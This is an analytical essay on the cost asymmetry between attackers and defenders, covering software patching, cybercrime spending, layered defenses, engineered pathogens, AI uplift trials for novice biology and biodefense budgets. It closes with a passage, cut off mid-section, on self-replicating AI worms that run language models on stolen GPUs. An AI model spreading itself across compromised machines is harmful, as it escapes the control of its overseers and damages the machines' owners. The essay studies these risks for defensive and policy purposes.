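Many organizations, with good reason, turn off automatic updates so they can test patches first. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The npm worms are another reason to delay, since a programmer whose tools fetch every new release immediately may be among the first victims.

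Other machines have no updates to install. Many cameras and routers of the kind Mirai infected never received automatic updates, and software companies eventually stop supporting old products. When Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it offered businesses another year of patches for $61 a machine. These customers pay for each machine, even though Microsoft writes each patch only once.

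Larger organizations also pay people to manage patches. In a ServiceNow survey reported in The Paypers' *Despite cybersecurity investments breaches increased in 2019* (2020), 69 percent of respondents planned to hire an average of five people for patching, at $650,000 a year per organization. In the same survey, 60 percent of breaches involved a flaw for which a patch was available. ServiceNow sells patch-management software, so it had an interest in these results.

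### Why some owners leave machines unpatched

An owner can reasonably ignore a free patch. August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, model users who find patching costly and who put each other at risk when they don't patch.

Suppose, using simple numbers that are not August and Tunca's, that patching costs an owner $5 and an infection would cost different owners anywhere from nothing to $100, spread evenly. An unpatched machine's chance of infection is half the share of machines that are unpatched. If nobody patched, the chance would be 50 percent, and anyone who would lose more than $10 to an infection should pay the $5. But each owner who patches makes the others safer, which gives them less reason to patch. If everyone else had patched, the last owner would face no risk and would waste the $5 by patching.

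The two effects balance when about 32 percent of machines are unpatched. An unpatched machine then has a 16 percent chance of infection, so an owner with $32 at stake expects to lose about $5 by not patching and doesn't care whether he patches. Owners with less at stake rationally don't patch. At that point, one more unpatched machine also adds about $2.50 to other owners' expected losses, which its owner has no reason to consider.

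For 10 million machines, the totals are:

| Policy | Unpatched | Cost of patching | Losses from infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners choose | 32% | $34.2 million | $7.9 million | $42.1 million |
| Owners who patch get $1.67 back | 26% | $37.1 million | $4.3 million | $41.4 million |
| Everyone must patch | 0% | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

The totals leave out the rebate because it only moves money between parties. A small rebate helps a little. Compulsory patching is the most expensive policy because it makes people spend $5 to protect machines on which they had very little to lose.

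In an earlier abstract of *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, August and Tunca also conclude that mandatory patching generally lowers both the vendor's profits and social welfare. In the published version, a rebate for patching works best for commercial software when the risk and the cost of patching are both high, and leaving the choice to users works best when either is low. For free software, a tax on use is usually the most effective policy, presumably because it drives away the people who value the software least and are least likely to patch it.

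According to Government Technology, Tunca thought the most practical approach was for the software company to spend more on the patches themselves. If a more reliable patch lets customers skip some of their testing, the higher shared cost reduces the cost per host. An extra $1 million spent on the patch would pay for itself if it saved 10 cents on each of 10 million machines.

The example above leaves out harm to people who don't run the software, such as the owners of the websites that Mirai flooded. If that harm is large enough, compulsory patching could be worthwhile. The example also assumes that the danger stays constant, whereas owners may react as it changes. *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* models users who turn protection on when infections become common and off again when they become rare. In this model, the infection never dies out because users turn protection off before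 it can.

August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, propose charging for the right to refuse updates. The cheaper version of a program would update itself, and a customer who wanted to decide when to patch would pay more. A hospital that needs to test every patch could buy that right, while a home user who never gets around to patching would probably take the discount and be protected.

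### Defense spending compared with criminal income

Some researchers have tried to measure how much more defenders spend than attackers. Anderson and colleagues did their 2012 study at the request of the British Ministry of Defence, after a widely doubted report put the annual cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion. They collected the best available figure for each type of crime and converted between British and world totals using Britain's share of world output, about 5 percent. They trust little beyond the orders of magnitude of their results.

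"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" estimates that criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen per year from crimes that exist only because of the Internet, such as selling fake antivirus software. Defense and indirect losses came to at least ten times as much. A network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. That spending was about 370 times the network's earnings, but it was aimed at all spam. If a third of it counts against this network, the ratio is about 120 to 1.

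Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found much the same pattern seven years later. The new computer crimes cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the infrastructure behind them cost tens of dollars, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Criminals also use that infrastructure for payment fraud, which cost each citizen tens of dollars, so the same defenses protect against both. With payment fraud included, defense spending and losses are about equal. Clayton (2020), who co-wrote the study, puts the ratio at 1,000 to 1 in his slides, with about $100 of defense for 10 cents of cybercrime per person. The group's ratios therefore range from about 1 to 1 up to 1,000 to 1, depending mainly on which crimes are counted and which rounded figures are used.

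These studies compare defense spending with what criminals take, but an offense advantage depends on what attackers spend. Criminals who stay in business presumably spend less than they earn, so the ratio of defense spending to attack spending would be higher than the ratio in these studies. The figures also cover every kind of online crime, so they are weak evidence about worms in particular.

Spending more on defense than we lose to cybercrime doesn't show that the money was wasted, because the studies cited here count only the losses that happened despite the defenses. CircleID's *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) is therefore unfair to defenders when it compares their spending to paying $50,000 to insure a $10,000 car. When Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, repeated Clayton's remark that we spend more on defense than we lose, a reader asked how much we would lose with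 no defenses, which nobody has measured.

Anderson and colleagues conclude from both studies that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. Arresting a gang protects every machine it would have attacked, including those whose owners never patch them, but it depends on the gang's own government being willing to help.

### The $1.32 and $131 figures

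Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, tried to compare the two sides' spending directly. Malone, a US Army major, wrote this master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, and its abstract says that a defender spends $1.32 for every dollar an attacker spends, or $131 in aggregate. He priced a cheap and an expensive combination of equipment, software and staff for each side:

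| Pairing | Attacker | Defender | Defender's cost per attacker dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | $27,070 | $35,625 | $1.32 |
| Both expensive | $519,008 | $1,358,926 | $2.62 |
| Cheap attacker, expensive defender | $27,070 | $1,358,926 | $50.20 |

The $1.32 comes from the cheap pairing alone, and most of it is salary. Malone assumes that the attacker uses a quarter of a security specialist's working year and the defender uses a third of a network specialist's. If the attacker also needed a third of a year, the defender would spend about the same as the attacker, 99 cents for every dollar.

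To get the aggregate figure, Malone in effect multiplied the ratios for the cheap and expensive pairings by 67, the number of American companies per attacker in his model, and averaged the results. Almost no evidence supports the 67. The security company Symantec had reported 82 targeted attacks on companies per day, which appears to be a total for all companies, but Malone multiplied it by 5.7 million companies and got 470 million attacks a day. He then timed a scanning program and calculated that roughly 86,000 attackers could scan that many machines, although scanning a machine is only a first step toward breaking into it.

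Malone's estimate of defenders' spending has problems too. He assumes that 21 percent of companies buy the expensive defense, but by his own account only the largest 0.3 percent have enough staff to need it. Under his assumption, American companies would spend about $1.8 trillion a year on computer security, more than a tenth of the country's economic output at the time. Malone concedes that this total looks high. If only the largest 0.3 percent bought the expensive defense, the total would drop to about $227 billion, and defenders would spend about $20 for every dollar attackers spend.

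His two case studies are no more reliable. For the 2007 attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic, he compares an estimated $72,000 for renting infected computers with $30.5 million of general security spending, a ratio of 424 to 1. Estonia would have spent much of that money anyway, and Malone had to estimate the government's share using American percentages. He also finds that Iran spent $7 for every dollar the makers of Stuxnet spent, but Slayton concluded that the makers probably spent far more than Iran.

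Malone calls his model heuristic, and neither headline figure is reliable enough to use as a measurement. In the model, one attacker and one company have similar costs. The defenders' disadvantage, and so any large ratio, appears only when each attacker can target many companies. But Malone assumed how many companies each attacker can target, so the thesis can't be used to estimate the real number.

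### What another layer of defense buys

A budget ratio doesn't reveal how much protection an extra dollar buys. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with several layers of defense, such as passwords, a firewall and software that looks for unusual activity. An attacker has to get through all of them. If n is the number of layers, p is the chance that any one layer fails, and N is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

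L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

One attempt gets through all n layers with probability p^n, so the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. When L is small, it is close to N·p^n, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the attacker's chance of success, but adding one layer multiplies that chance by about p.

Lohn's example uses quite weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time. Ten of them hold five attempts to about a one in 1,000 chance of success. Keeping the chance there as attempts increase takes surprisingly few extra layers:

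| Independent attempts | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 10 |
| 5,000 | About 18 |
| 5 million | About 26 |
| 5 billion | About 35 |

The result assumes that each attempt is independent of the others and that a method that defeats one layer does not also defeat the next. Ordinary worms don't make independent attempts. Lohn writes that a worm's attempts on a given target "typically all fail or all succeed", since every copy does the same thing. The thousandth copy of Slammer to reach a patched server was no more likely to get in than the first. Lohn is concerned that AI agents could make each attempt different, but the formula suggests that defenders could cope with a great many such attempts.

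Layered defenses would do worse against attackers who learn. If an attacker always knows how to defeat a layer after one failed try, and the layer stays defeated, n layers hold out for only about 2n attempts. In that case the defenders have to catch the attacker before he finishes. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 separate attackers and 15 layers, where each layer takes about 20 tries to break and each try has a 5 percent chance of detection. The chance that any of them gets through is just under 5 percent, and doubling the number of layers reduces it to roughly one in 100 million. Lohn assumes that defenders repair every layer after each detection and that attackers don't share what they learn. Copies of one worm might well share it, since they all belong to the same attacker.

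### From one target to millions

Lohn's formula covers a single target. If M machines each face N independent attempts, the expected number of breaches is about M·N·p^n. Lohn doesn't make this calculation, but with p at 0.43, a thousandfold increase in M takes about eight more layers to offset, the same as for N.

A defender needs eight more layers on a machine when attempts on it multiply by a thousand, and eight more on every machine when the number of machines multiplies by a thousand. Protecting 1,000 machines with ten layers each means running 10,000 layers, while protecting 1 million machines with 18 each means running 18 million. If every layer costs the same, the cost per machine rises by 80 percent. Defenders therefore still have to pay for each machine, despite Lohn's encouraging result.

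Keeping the number of breaches constant is a demanding goal, though. A country with a thousand times as many machines might accept a thousand times as many breaches, in which case it would need no extra layers.

Defenders can also aim to push a replicator's R below one. If R is 2 and each copy gets one try at each machine, one more layer of defense that fails 43 percent of the time reduces R to 0.86. If R is 10, it takes three such layers. But this works only if each layer fails independently on each machine. If everyone buys the same product and the worm either always gets past it or never does, there is a 43 percent chance that R stays at 2 everywhere. An AI worm that tries each machine many times in different ways would also be more likely to get through each layer, so defenders would need more layers.

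### Organizations with small security budgets

Most organizations can't manage eighteen layers of defense. About 79 percent of the American companies in Malone's census data had fewer than ten employees, and he notes that many small companies have antivirus software but no technical staff. Even his cheap defense would cost a nine-person company about $4,000 per employee, while his expensive one can serve about 1,300 people at just over $1,000 each. Much of the cost of security is fixed within each organization, so small organizations pay more per person for worse protection.

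Defenders can avoid some of the cost of protecting each machine by using somebody else's computers. A company that rents its email service doesn't have to patch a mail server, because the provider does that for all its customers. In 2012, Anderson and colleagues expected spam to drive people toward Google and Microsoft for this reason. But customers still have to choose their own settings and manage their own passwords. By 2019, Anderson and colleagues thought badly configured systems might cause as many breaches as phishing, and they connected this to the move to the cloud.

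### Using AI to find the flaws first

AI is making the shared part of defense cheaper. In the final of a U.S. government contest in August 2025, AI systems searched widely used software for planted flaws and wrote patches for them at an average cost of about $152 a task. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave large technology companies and maintainers of open-source software access to a powerful unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important programs before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

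These projects mostly reduce G, the cost of shared defense in the earlier cost functions. If AI cut the cost of writing a patch from $500,000 to $20,000, the bill for protecting 10 million machines would fall from $50.5 million to $50.02 million, a saving of less than 1 percent. When Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found. Each patch also has to reach every machine that runs the program. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out where the flaw was, and AI can speed up that work too.

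The saving is much larger when AI finds a flaw before a program ships, because then nobody has to install a patch. Software companies can also put many fixes into one update, so 50 repaired flaws need only one restart. AI might also reduce the cost per host directly by testing patches against each organization's own programs. Lohn suggests that AI could also sort through false alarms, which would let defenders make their alerts more sensitive. These savings would change the balance more than cheaper searching would, but there is far less evidence of their size.

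### Worms that install patches

Defenders could in principle also protect machines at zero marginal cost, by releasing a self-replicating program of their own. Somebody tried this in August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster began infecting Windows computers. The new worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

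Welchia was meant to help, but it did a lot of damage. It searched for machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and it disrupted Air Canada's check-in system. Its maker avoided the work of contacting each owner, but the owners were still left with the expensive part of patching. Their machines restarted without warning, with a patch they hadn't tested. If an organization had delayed the patch because it broke an important program, Welchia installed it anyway and broke the program.

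Security professionals mostly rejected the idea afterward. Breaking into someone's computer is illegal in most countries, even to repair it, and the maker of a helpful worm can't recall it if it contains a mistake. The helpful worm also has to spread faster than the worm it is meant to stop, which makes network congestion hard to avoid.

Police forces have since found a more controlled way to reach many victims at once, by taking over the servers criminals use to send commands to infected machines. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this method to remove malware called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. After obtaining court warrants, the FBI sent the malware's built-in self-delete command. The command was the same for every machine, so cleaning one more cost the FBI almost nothing, but deleting PlugX didn't protect the computer against the next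 infection.

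## Does the same asymmetry hold for engineered pathogens?

A pathogen can reach more victims without more work or material from the attacker only if it is contagious. Anthrax almost never spreads between people, so infecting twice as many people takes about twice as much material. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States made 22 people ill and killed five, and none of the 22 infected anyone else.

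Such an attack can still cost defenders far more than it costs the attacker. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimated that decontaminating the affected buildings cost about $320 million, or more than $14 million for each person infected. But the attacker couldn't have reached another thousand people without preparing more material, so his marginal cost was above zero.

A contagious pathogen replicates itself in the people it infects. In the simple epidemic model, a pathogen with an R of 2.5, roughly that of the first COVID-19 strains, eventually infects about 89 percent of a population that has no immunity and takes no precautions. In a country of 50 million, that is about 45 million people, and an attacker would have paid to infect only the first few.

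Pathogens spread much more slowly than computer worms. Slammer reached almost all of its victims in 10 minutes, while each round of COVID-19 infection took around five days. Defenders therefore have time to react, but they can't send out a vaccine over the Internet as they would a patch.

### A dollar per square kilometer

Articles about biological weapons often repeat a cost comparison from 1969. Salhani (2009), in *Global urban threats*, gives the cost of a large attack on civilians as $2,000 per square kilometer with conventional weapons, $800 with nerve gas and $1 with biological agents. Other versions give $800 for nuclear weapons and $600 for nerve gas. Writers usually credit the figures to experts who advised the United Nations in 1969, but they tend to quote them without showing a calculation.

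*Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), a United Nations report by fourteen experts, gives no price per square kilometer in its chapter on costs or in its conclusion. The conclusion states that these weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". In the foreword, however, Secretary-General U Thant repeats his earlier warning that countries could make the weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly". He was describing production of the agent, while the experts also counted testing, storage, transport and delivery.

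Wherever it came from, the $1 figure describes a weapon with a low but constant marginal cost. At $1 per square kilometer, twice the area costs twice as much, and covering 100,000 square kilometers, the upper limit the UN experts gave for one attack, would cost $100,000. The figure doesn't account for contagion, because travelers carry a contagious agent into new areas at no cost to the attacker. The comparison also seems to leave out the fixed cost, which is what people who study biological weapons mostly argue about.

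### Esvelt's argument

Esvelt (2022), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that this fixed cost is falling toward a level that individuals could meet. He wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that could credibly cause a new pandemic, and he thinks this missing knowledge is the main obstacle for an attacker. But some research projects were trying to find such viruses in animals and publish them, ranked by threat. He estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to misuse such a discovery.

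A scientist who published the discovery would cover most of the fixed cost for everyone who might misuse it. The National Security Agency did much the same for the makers of WannaCry, although it had not meant to publish its exploit.

Esvelt also cites research finding that a typical new biological technique takes about a year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 years to reach high school students. These figures may overstate how fast the hardest techniques spread if the research mostly followed techniques that people had managed to simplify.

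The other half of his argument is that vaccines come too late. Governments aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. An attacker could also start several outbreaks at once, which would be harder to contain than a single natural one.

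Esvelt doesn't expect governments to release such pathogens, which he calls strategically useless to states because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. He worries about people he calls zealots, who want mass death for its own sake, not as a means of coercion. He guesses that more than 1,000 of them might take an interest, though few would have the skills. He considers such a catastrophe not especially likely, but so destructive that even a tiny chance of it is intolerable.

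### Objections about the fixed cost

Few people dispute that a contagious pathogen costs an attacker nothing per extra victim, since COVID-19 spread around the world without anyone paying for it. Most objections are about whether an attacker could start such an outbreak.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concludes that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programs rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so the work depends on specialized knowledge that is hard to get from written instructions. In an article with the same main title, she finds that management and organization also held back smaller programs, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made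 this worse, because people who have to hide their work can't freely share what they learn.

Both sides cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Esvelt notes that one of its members was a graduate-trained virologist, which shows that a group planning mass murder can recruit someone with relevant training. But the cult's biological attacks caused no known deaths, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that recruiting an expert isn't enough.

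Not every program failed. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that the American program had produced usable weapons, although President Nixon's decision to end it in 1969 gave the impression that it had not. But that program had the resources of a superpower, so its success is weak evidence of what individuals could do.

Past programs are also an imperfect guide because armies generally want weapons they can aim. Many of the agents they developed don't spread easily between people, and the programs had to produce and store them in large quantities. An attacker with a contagious pathogen avoids much of that expense because the pathogen replicates in its victims, but Ouagrham-Gormley's point about specialized knowledge still applies.

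The attacker also can't know in advance whether the pathogen will spread. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes this point about biological weapons in general in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2015). He writes that states have little experience using such weapons and no realistic way to simulate their effects without experimenting on huge numbers of people.

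The chance of failure multiplies the fixed cost of an engineered pathogen. If preparing one costs $2 million and one attempt in 20 leads to a self-sustaining outbreak, each success costs an average of $40 million. That would stop most individuals, but it is tiny compared with the damage a pandemic would do. High fixed costs and frequent failures make an attack less likely, but they don't limit the harm if one succeeds.

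### Spread that the attacker can't steer

The UN experts warned that large-scale use would endanger the country that started it as much as the one it attacked. Nobody can design a respiratory virus to avoid particular countries, whereas a worm's maker can at least try to program it to spare certain machines.

Suppose a state of 50 million people released a pathogen with an R of 2.5 in another country. If it spread worldwide and nobody took precautions, the state could expect about 45 million infections among its own people, the same as any other country of its size. To avoid this, it would have to vaccinate them beforehand and pay for each person, as a defender would. Vaccinating millions of people against a disease that nobody else had noticed would also reveal the plan.

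Koblentz adds that biological weapons make poor deterrents. A nuclear power can display its missiles without making them easier to stop, but a state that reveals which biological agent it has lets its enemies prepare vaccines, masks and treatments. He was answering a proposal to replace nuclear weapons with non-contagious biological ones. His reasons apply to states that want to coerce others, not to a zealot who makes no threats.

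The risk of a pathogen spreading back home doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to infect his own country. But the people with the least to lose from an outbreak mostly lack the money and skills to engineer a pathogen, and the people best able to do it have the most to lose. How long that remains true depends on how much money and skill the work continues to require.

### Has AI lowered the fixed cost?

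*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of whether AI models help beginners do practical biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the Internet (77 people) or only the Internet (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the skills biosecurity experts worry about.

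Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the Internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect. The AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to more than two and a half times the Internet group's.

Other results favored AI somewhat. In one of the three core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the Internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also built a statistical model that combined the tasks. They estimated that the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32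 times as likely to succeed on the core sequence as a whole (0.69 to 2.35).

If each attempt costs the same and people keep trying until one succeeds, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Raising the success rate 1.32-fold would therefore cut the average cost by about 24 percent. The interval runs from a 57 percent cut to a 45 percent increase. Even a 57 percent cut wouldn't bring a project that only a state can afford within an individual's budget.

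The researchers also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies. A real attacker would have to pay for both and hide them, and the trial can't show whether AI makes either cheaper.

Participants often had trouble getting good answers from the models. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models suggested wrong materials for one task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. As the trial went on, the AI group thought the models helped less, while the group without AI increasingly thought AI would have helped.

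Tests of written plans had suggested a larger effect. In a small trial that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people who used the model to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the Internet. Writing a plan requires no laboratory work, which may be why the difference was so much greater.

Models have improved since the Hong trial, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. If it is right, AI may so far have reduced the fixed cost most for groups that already had the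 money and staff to cover much of it.

### What early detection is worth

Defense against a pandemic combines shared and per-host spending, as patching does. Surveillance by sequencing is the clearest example of shared spending. Laboratories read all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other ports of entry, then look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, so they don't need to know in advance which pathogen to look for. Esvelt estimated that the United States could cover all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at major airports worldwide might cost only tens of millions.

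Surveillance protects people only by letting them take precautions sooner. Suppose one infected person starts an outbreak with an R of 2.5 and a new round of infections every five days. Once authorities detect it, masks, distancing and better ventilation cut R to 1.2. The table shows how many people have caught the disease by day 100, when a vaccine might be ready.

| Precautions begin | People infected by day 100 |
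|---|---|
| Day 30 | About 18,000 |
| Day 60 | About 1.3 million |
| Never | Most of a country of 50 million |

Detecting the outbreak a month earlier cuts infections about 70-fold. The precautions slow the spread enough for a vaccine to help, but they don't stop it, since R stays above one. Ten simultaneous outbreaks would multiply the first two figures by about ten. The country would still have time to vaccinate if it detected them by day 30.

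A real outbreak wouldn't follow this schedule neatly. People tire of precautions, and 100 days is a goal that no country has met for a new disease. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months.

### The bill for a country of 50 million

Per-host defense costs more. The table prices the main measures for a country of 50 million people:

| Measure | Type | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing at ports of entry | Shared | Esvelt's American figure, scaled by population | $150 million a year |
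| Planning for stockpiles | Shared | A permanent staff and regular exercises | $20 million a year |
| Designing vaccines | Shared | Five candidates at $68 million each | $340 million |
| Respirators for essential workers | Per host | $300 each for one person in seven | $2.1 billion |
| Vaccine doses | Per host | Two per person at $70 each | $7 billion |
| Germicidal lamps | Per building | 10 square meters of shared space per person | $50 billion to $100 billion a year |

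The planning budget is invented. Gouglas and colleagues (2018) estimated that taking one vaccine candidate through early clinical trials costs $31 million to $68 million, if nothing goes wrong. The table uses the higher figure and allows for four failures, but leaves out the large final trials, which could add hundreds of millions of dollars.

The $70 for each dose is about $30 for the vaccine, the price the US government paid Pfizer in 2022, plus $40 for giving the injection, Medicare's standard payment. The American list price later rose above $100 a dose. At $130, the bill would be $17 billion.

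Esvelt's $300 is an upper limit on the price of a respirator comfortable enough to wear all day and reliable enough for a very deadly pandemic, which nobody had developed when he wrote. His wording could also mean $300 for every resident, which would raise the total to $15 billion. An ordinary reusable rubber respirator costs around $30 to $40, so buying one for everyone would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

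Excluding the cost of the lamps, the country would spend about $9.7 billion by the end of the first year of an attack, and about 95 percent of that would go to per-host costs. The claim about defenders therefore holds for pathogens at least as well as for computers. If an attacker spent $40 million to start the outbreak, the defenders would spend about 240 times as much.

The country would still be wise to spend the $9.7 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* puts the total economic cost of COVID-19 to Europe at more than €1.8 trillion. Divided among the roughly 450 million people of the European Union, that is about €4,000 each, or €200 billion for a country of 50 million. If the estimate covers the whole continent, the country's share is closer to €120 billion. If a euro is treated as a dollar for simplicity, the spending would pay for itself by preventing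 about 8 percent of the smaller loss.

These economic losses don't include a value for the deaths. Cutler and Summers (2020) included deaths and lasting illness when they estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about half of it in lost output. Scaled to 50 million people, their total comes to roughly $2.4 trillion.

Timing also helps defenders. An owner has to patch a computer before a worm arrives, whether or not one ever does, but a country buys most of its vaccine doses after a pandemic begins. Before then, it needs only the sequencing, the planning and the respirators. If the respirators last ten years, the three together cost about $384 million a year, or less than $8 per resident.

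Spending on readiness also protects against natural disease. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that outbreaks of animal viruses in people cost Europe an average of about €45 billion a year, excluding laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. For a country of 50 million, that is €3 billion to €5 billion a year. The $384 million would pay for itself if it reduced natural losses by 8 to 13 percent, even if nobody attacked.

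As with patching, the country could stop the spread without protecting everyone. At an R of 2.5, it would need to vaccinate 30 million people instead of 50 million. But this depends on the vaccine preventing people from passing on the infection. The COVID-19 vaccines did that only partly, and the effect faded within months.

An outbreak can also force defenders to protect far more people than it infects. When a pilgrim brought smallpox to Yugoslavia in 1972, 175 people fell ill, and the government vaccinated about 18 million, or roughly 100,000 for each case. The outbreak was over within about two months. Yugoslavia could vaccinate so many people in that time because a smallpox vaccine already existed.

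### Air treatment in buildings

Treating the air in buildings is by far the largest item in the table. Esvelt favors lamps whose ultraviolet light kills airborne viruses but barely penetrates skin or eyes. One lamp protects everybody in a room without anyone having to wear a mask or accept a vaccine. He put their cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters at 2022 prices.

He expects employers to pay for the lamps because they would also prevent ordinary illness. He cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or around $2,000 per worker. If each worker has 10 square meters of space, the lamps would cost an employer $1,000 to $2,000 per worker every year. They would have to prevent between half and all of those losses to break even, so his expectation looks too optimistic at that price.

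If the price fell by 90 percent, preventing 5 to 10 percent of the losses would be enough. Small lamps have since sold for several hundred dollars each, so the cost may already have fallen considerably. Esvelt also cautions that nobody had measured how well the lamps reduce infections among people in real buildings, and that authorities would need more safety studies before raising exposure limits.

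The idea of protecting people through buildings predates these lamps. In 1969 the UN experts estimated that civil defense against chemical and biological attack would cost a developed country of 100 million to 200 million people more than $15 billion to $25 billion. That is at least $125 a person, or more than $1,000 in today's money. Shelters with filtered air, for only part of the population, accounted for roughly $5 billion to $10 billion of that. The rest was for detection and warning systems, communications and medical aid. The experts added that no shelter program could provide complete protection, whatever it cost. Unlike an empty shelter, modern air treatment gives people some benefit in ordinary years.

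### Vaccines that spread by themselves

Defenders could avoid most of the per-host cost if a vaccine spread from person to person. As with an attacker's seeds, if each vaccinated person immunizes an average of R others and R is below one, each dose protects 1/(1−R) people. At an R of 0.5, a $70 dose protects two people for $35 each. If R were above one, the vaccine could keep spreading, and protecting another person would cost nothing.

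The oral polio vaccine already spreads from person to person to some extent. It contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children shed for several weeks, and some of the people around them catch it and become immune. A dose costs well under a dollar, and a volunteer can give it as drops in the mouth. The vaccine is the main reason polio fell from an estimated 350,000 cases in 1988 to a few hundred or fewer cases of wild polio in most recent years. Health workers still give hundreds of millions of doses a year because the vaccine virus doesn't spread reliably enough to replace direct vaccination.

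That ability to spread also causes the vaccine's worst harm. In about one in 2.7 million doses, the weakened virus paralyzes the child who receives it or someone close to that child. The virus soon runs out of new hosts where most people are immune, but where few are, it can circulate for a year or more and regain the ability to paralyze. In 2020, outbreaks of this kind paralyzed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared with 140 cases caused by wild polio.

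In 2016, health authorities tried to remove part of this risk by withdrawing one of the three virus types from the oral vaccine, because that type no longer existed in the wild. But the vaccine form was still circulating in some places, and children born after the change had little protection against it. A 2024 evaluation for the global polio program called the withdrawal an "unqualified failure". By then, outbreaks of that type had paralyzed more than 3,300 children. Defenders had spent little to release the vaccine virus, but responding to these outbreaks had cost about $1.8 billion.

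Scientists have since developed a version of the vaccine that is much less likely to regain its strength. Health workers have given more than a billion doses of it, and it has started some outbreaks, but probably far fewer than the old version would have.

Nuismer and colleagues (2016) proposed reducing the danger with vaccines that spread only weakly. With R below one, each chain of transmission dies out, so the virus has less opportunity to change. But weak spread also saves less money, because someone still has to deliver many doses. To bring the marginal cost to zero, defenders would have to release a vaccine that they can't recall.

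Researchers have mostly pursued self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which are hard to vaccinate one by one. In a field trial on a small Spanish island, Torres and colleagues (2001) vaccinated about half of the rabbits they caught, and roughly half of the others later developed antibodies. Lentzos and colleagues (2022) object that nobody can reliably predict how the vaccine viruses will evolve or where they will spread, and that releasing them would weaken international norms against self-spreading viruses. In humans, a person who catches a vaccine from a neighbor has not consented to it, and a live virus can be dangerous to someone with a weak immune system.

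A spreading vaccine would also be late in an attack. In the earlier example, an outbreak that nobody slowed would infect most of the country by day 100. A vaccine released that day and spreading at the same rate would have few people left to protect. It could help only if masks and distancing had already slowed the pathogen, but those precautions would slow the vaccine too.

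## Is the cost still zero when an AI worm runs on stolen computers?

Any machine that Slammer infected could carry on the attack. An AI worm, however, has to run a language model for every target, and most computers can't run one good enough to break into other machines. The self-spreading models in the two main experiments ran on graphics processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, and recent chips of that class cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each. A worm can use a stolen chip for free, but it first has to reach a machine that has one.

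### What the Toronto worm did

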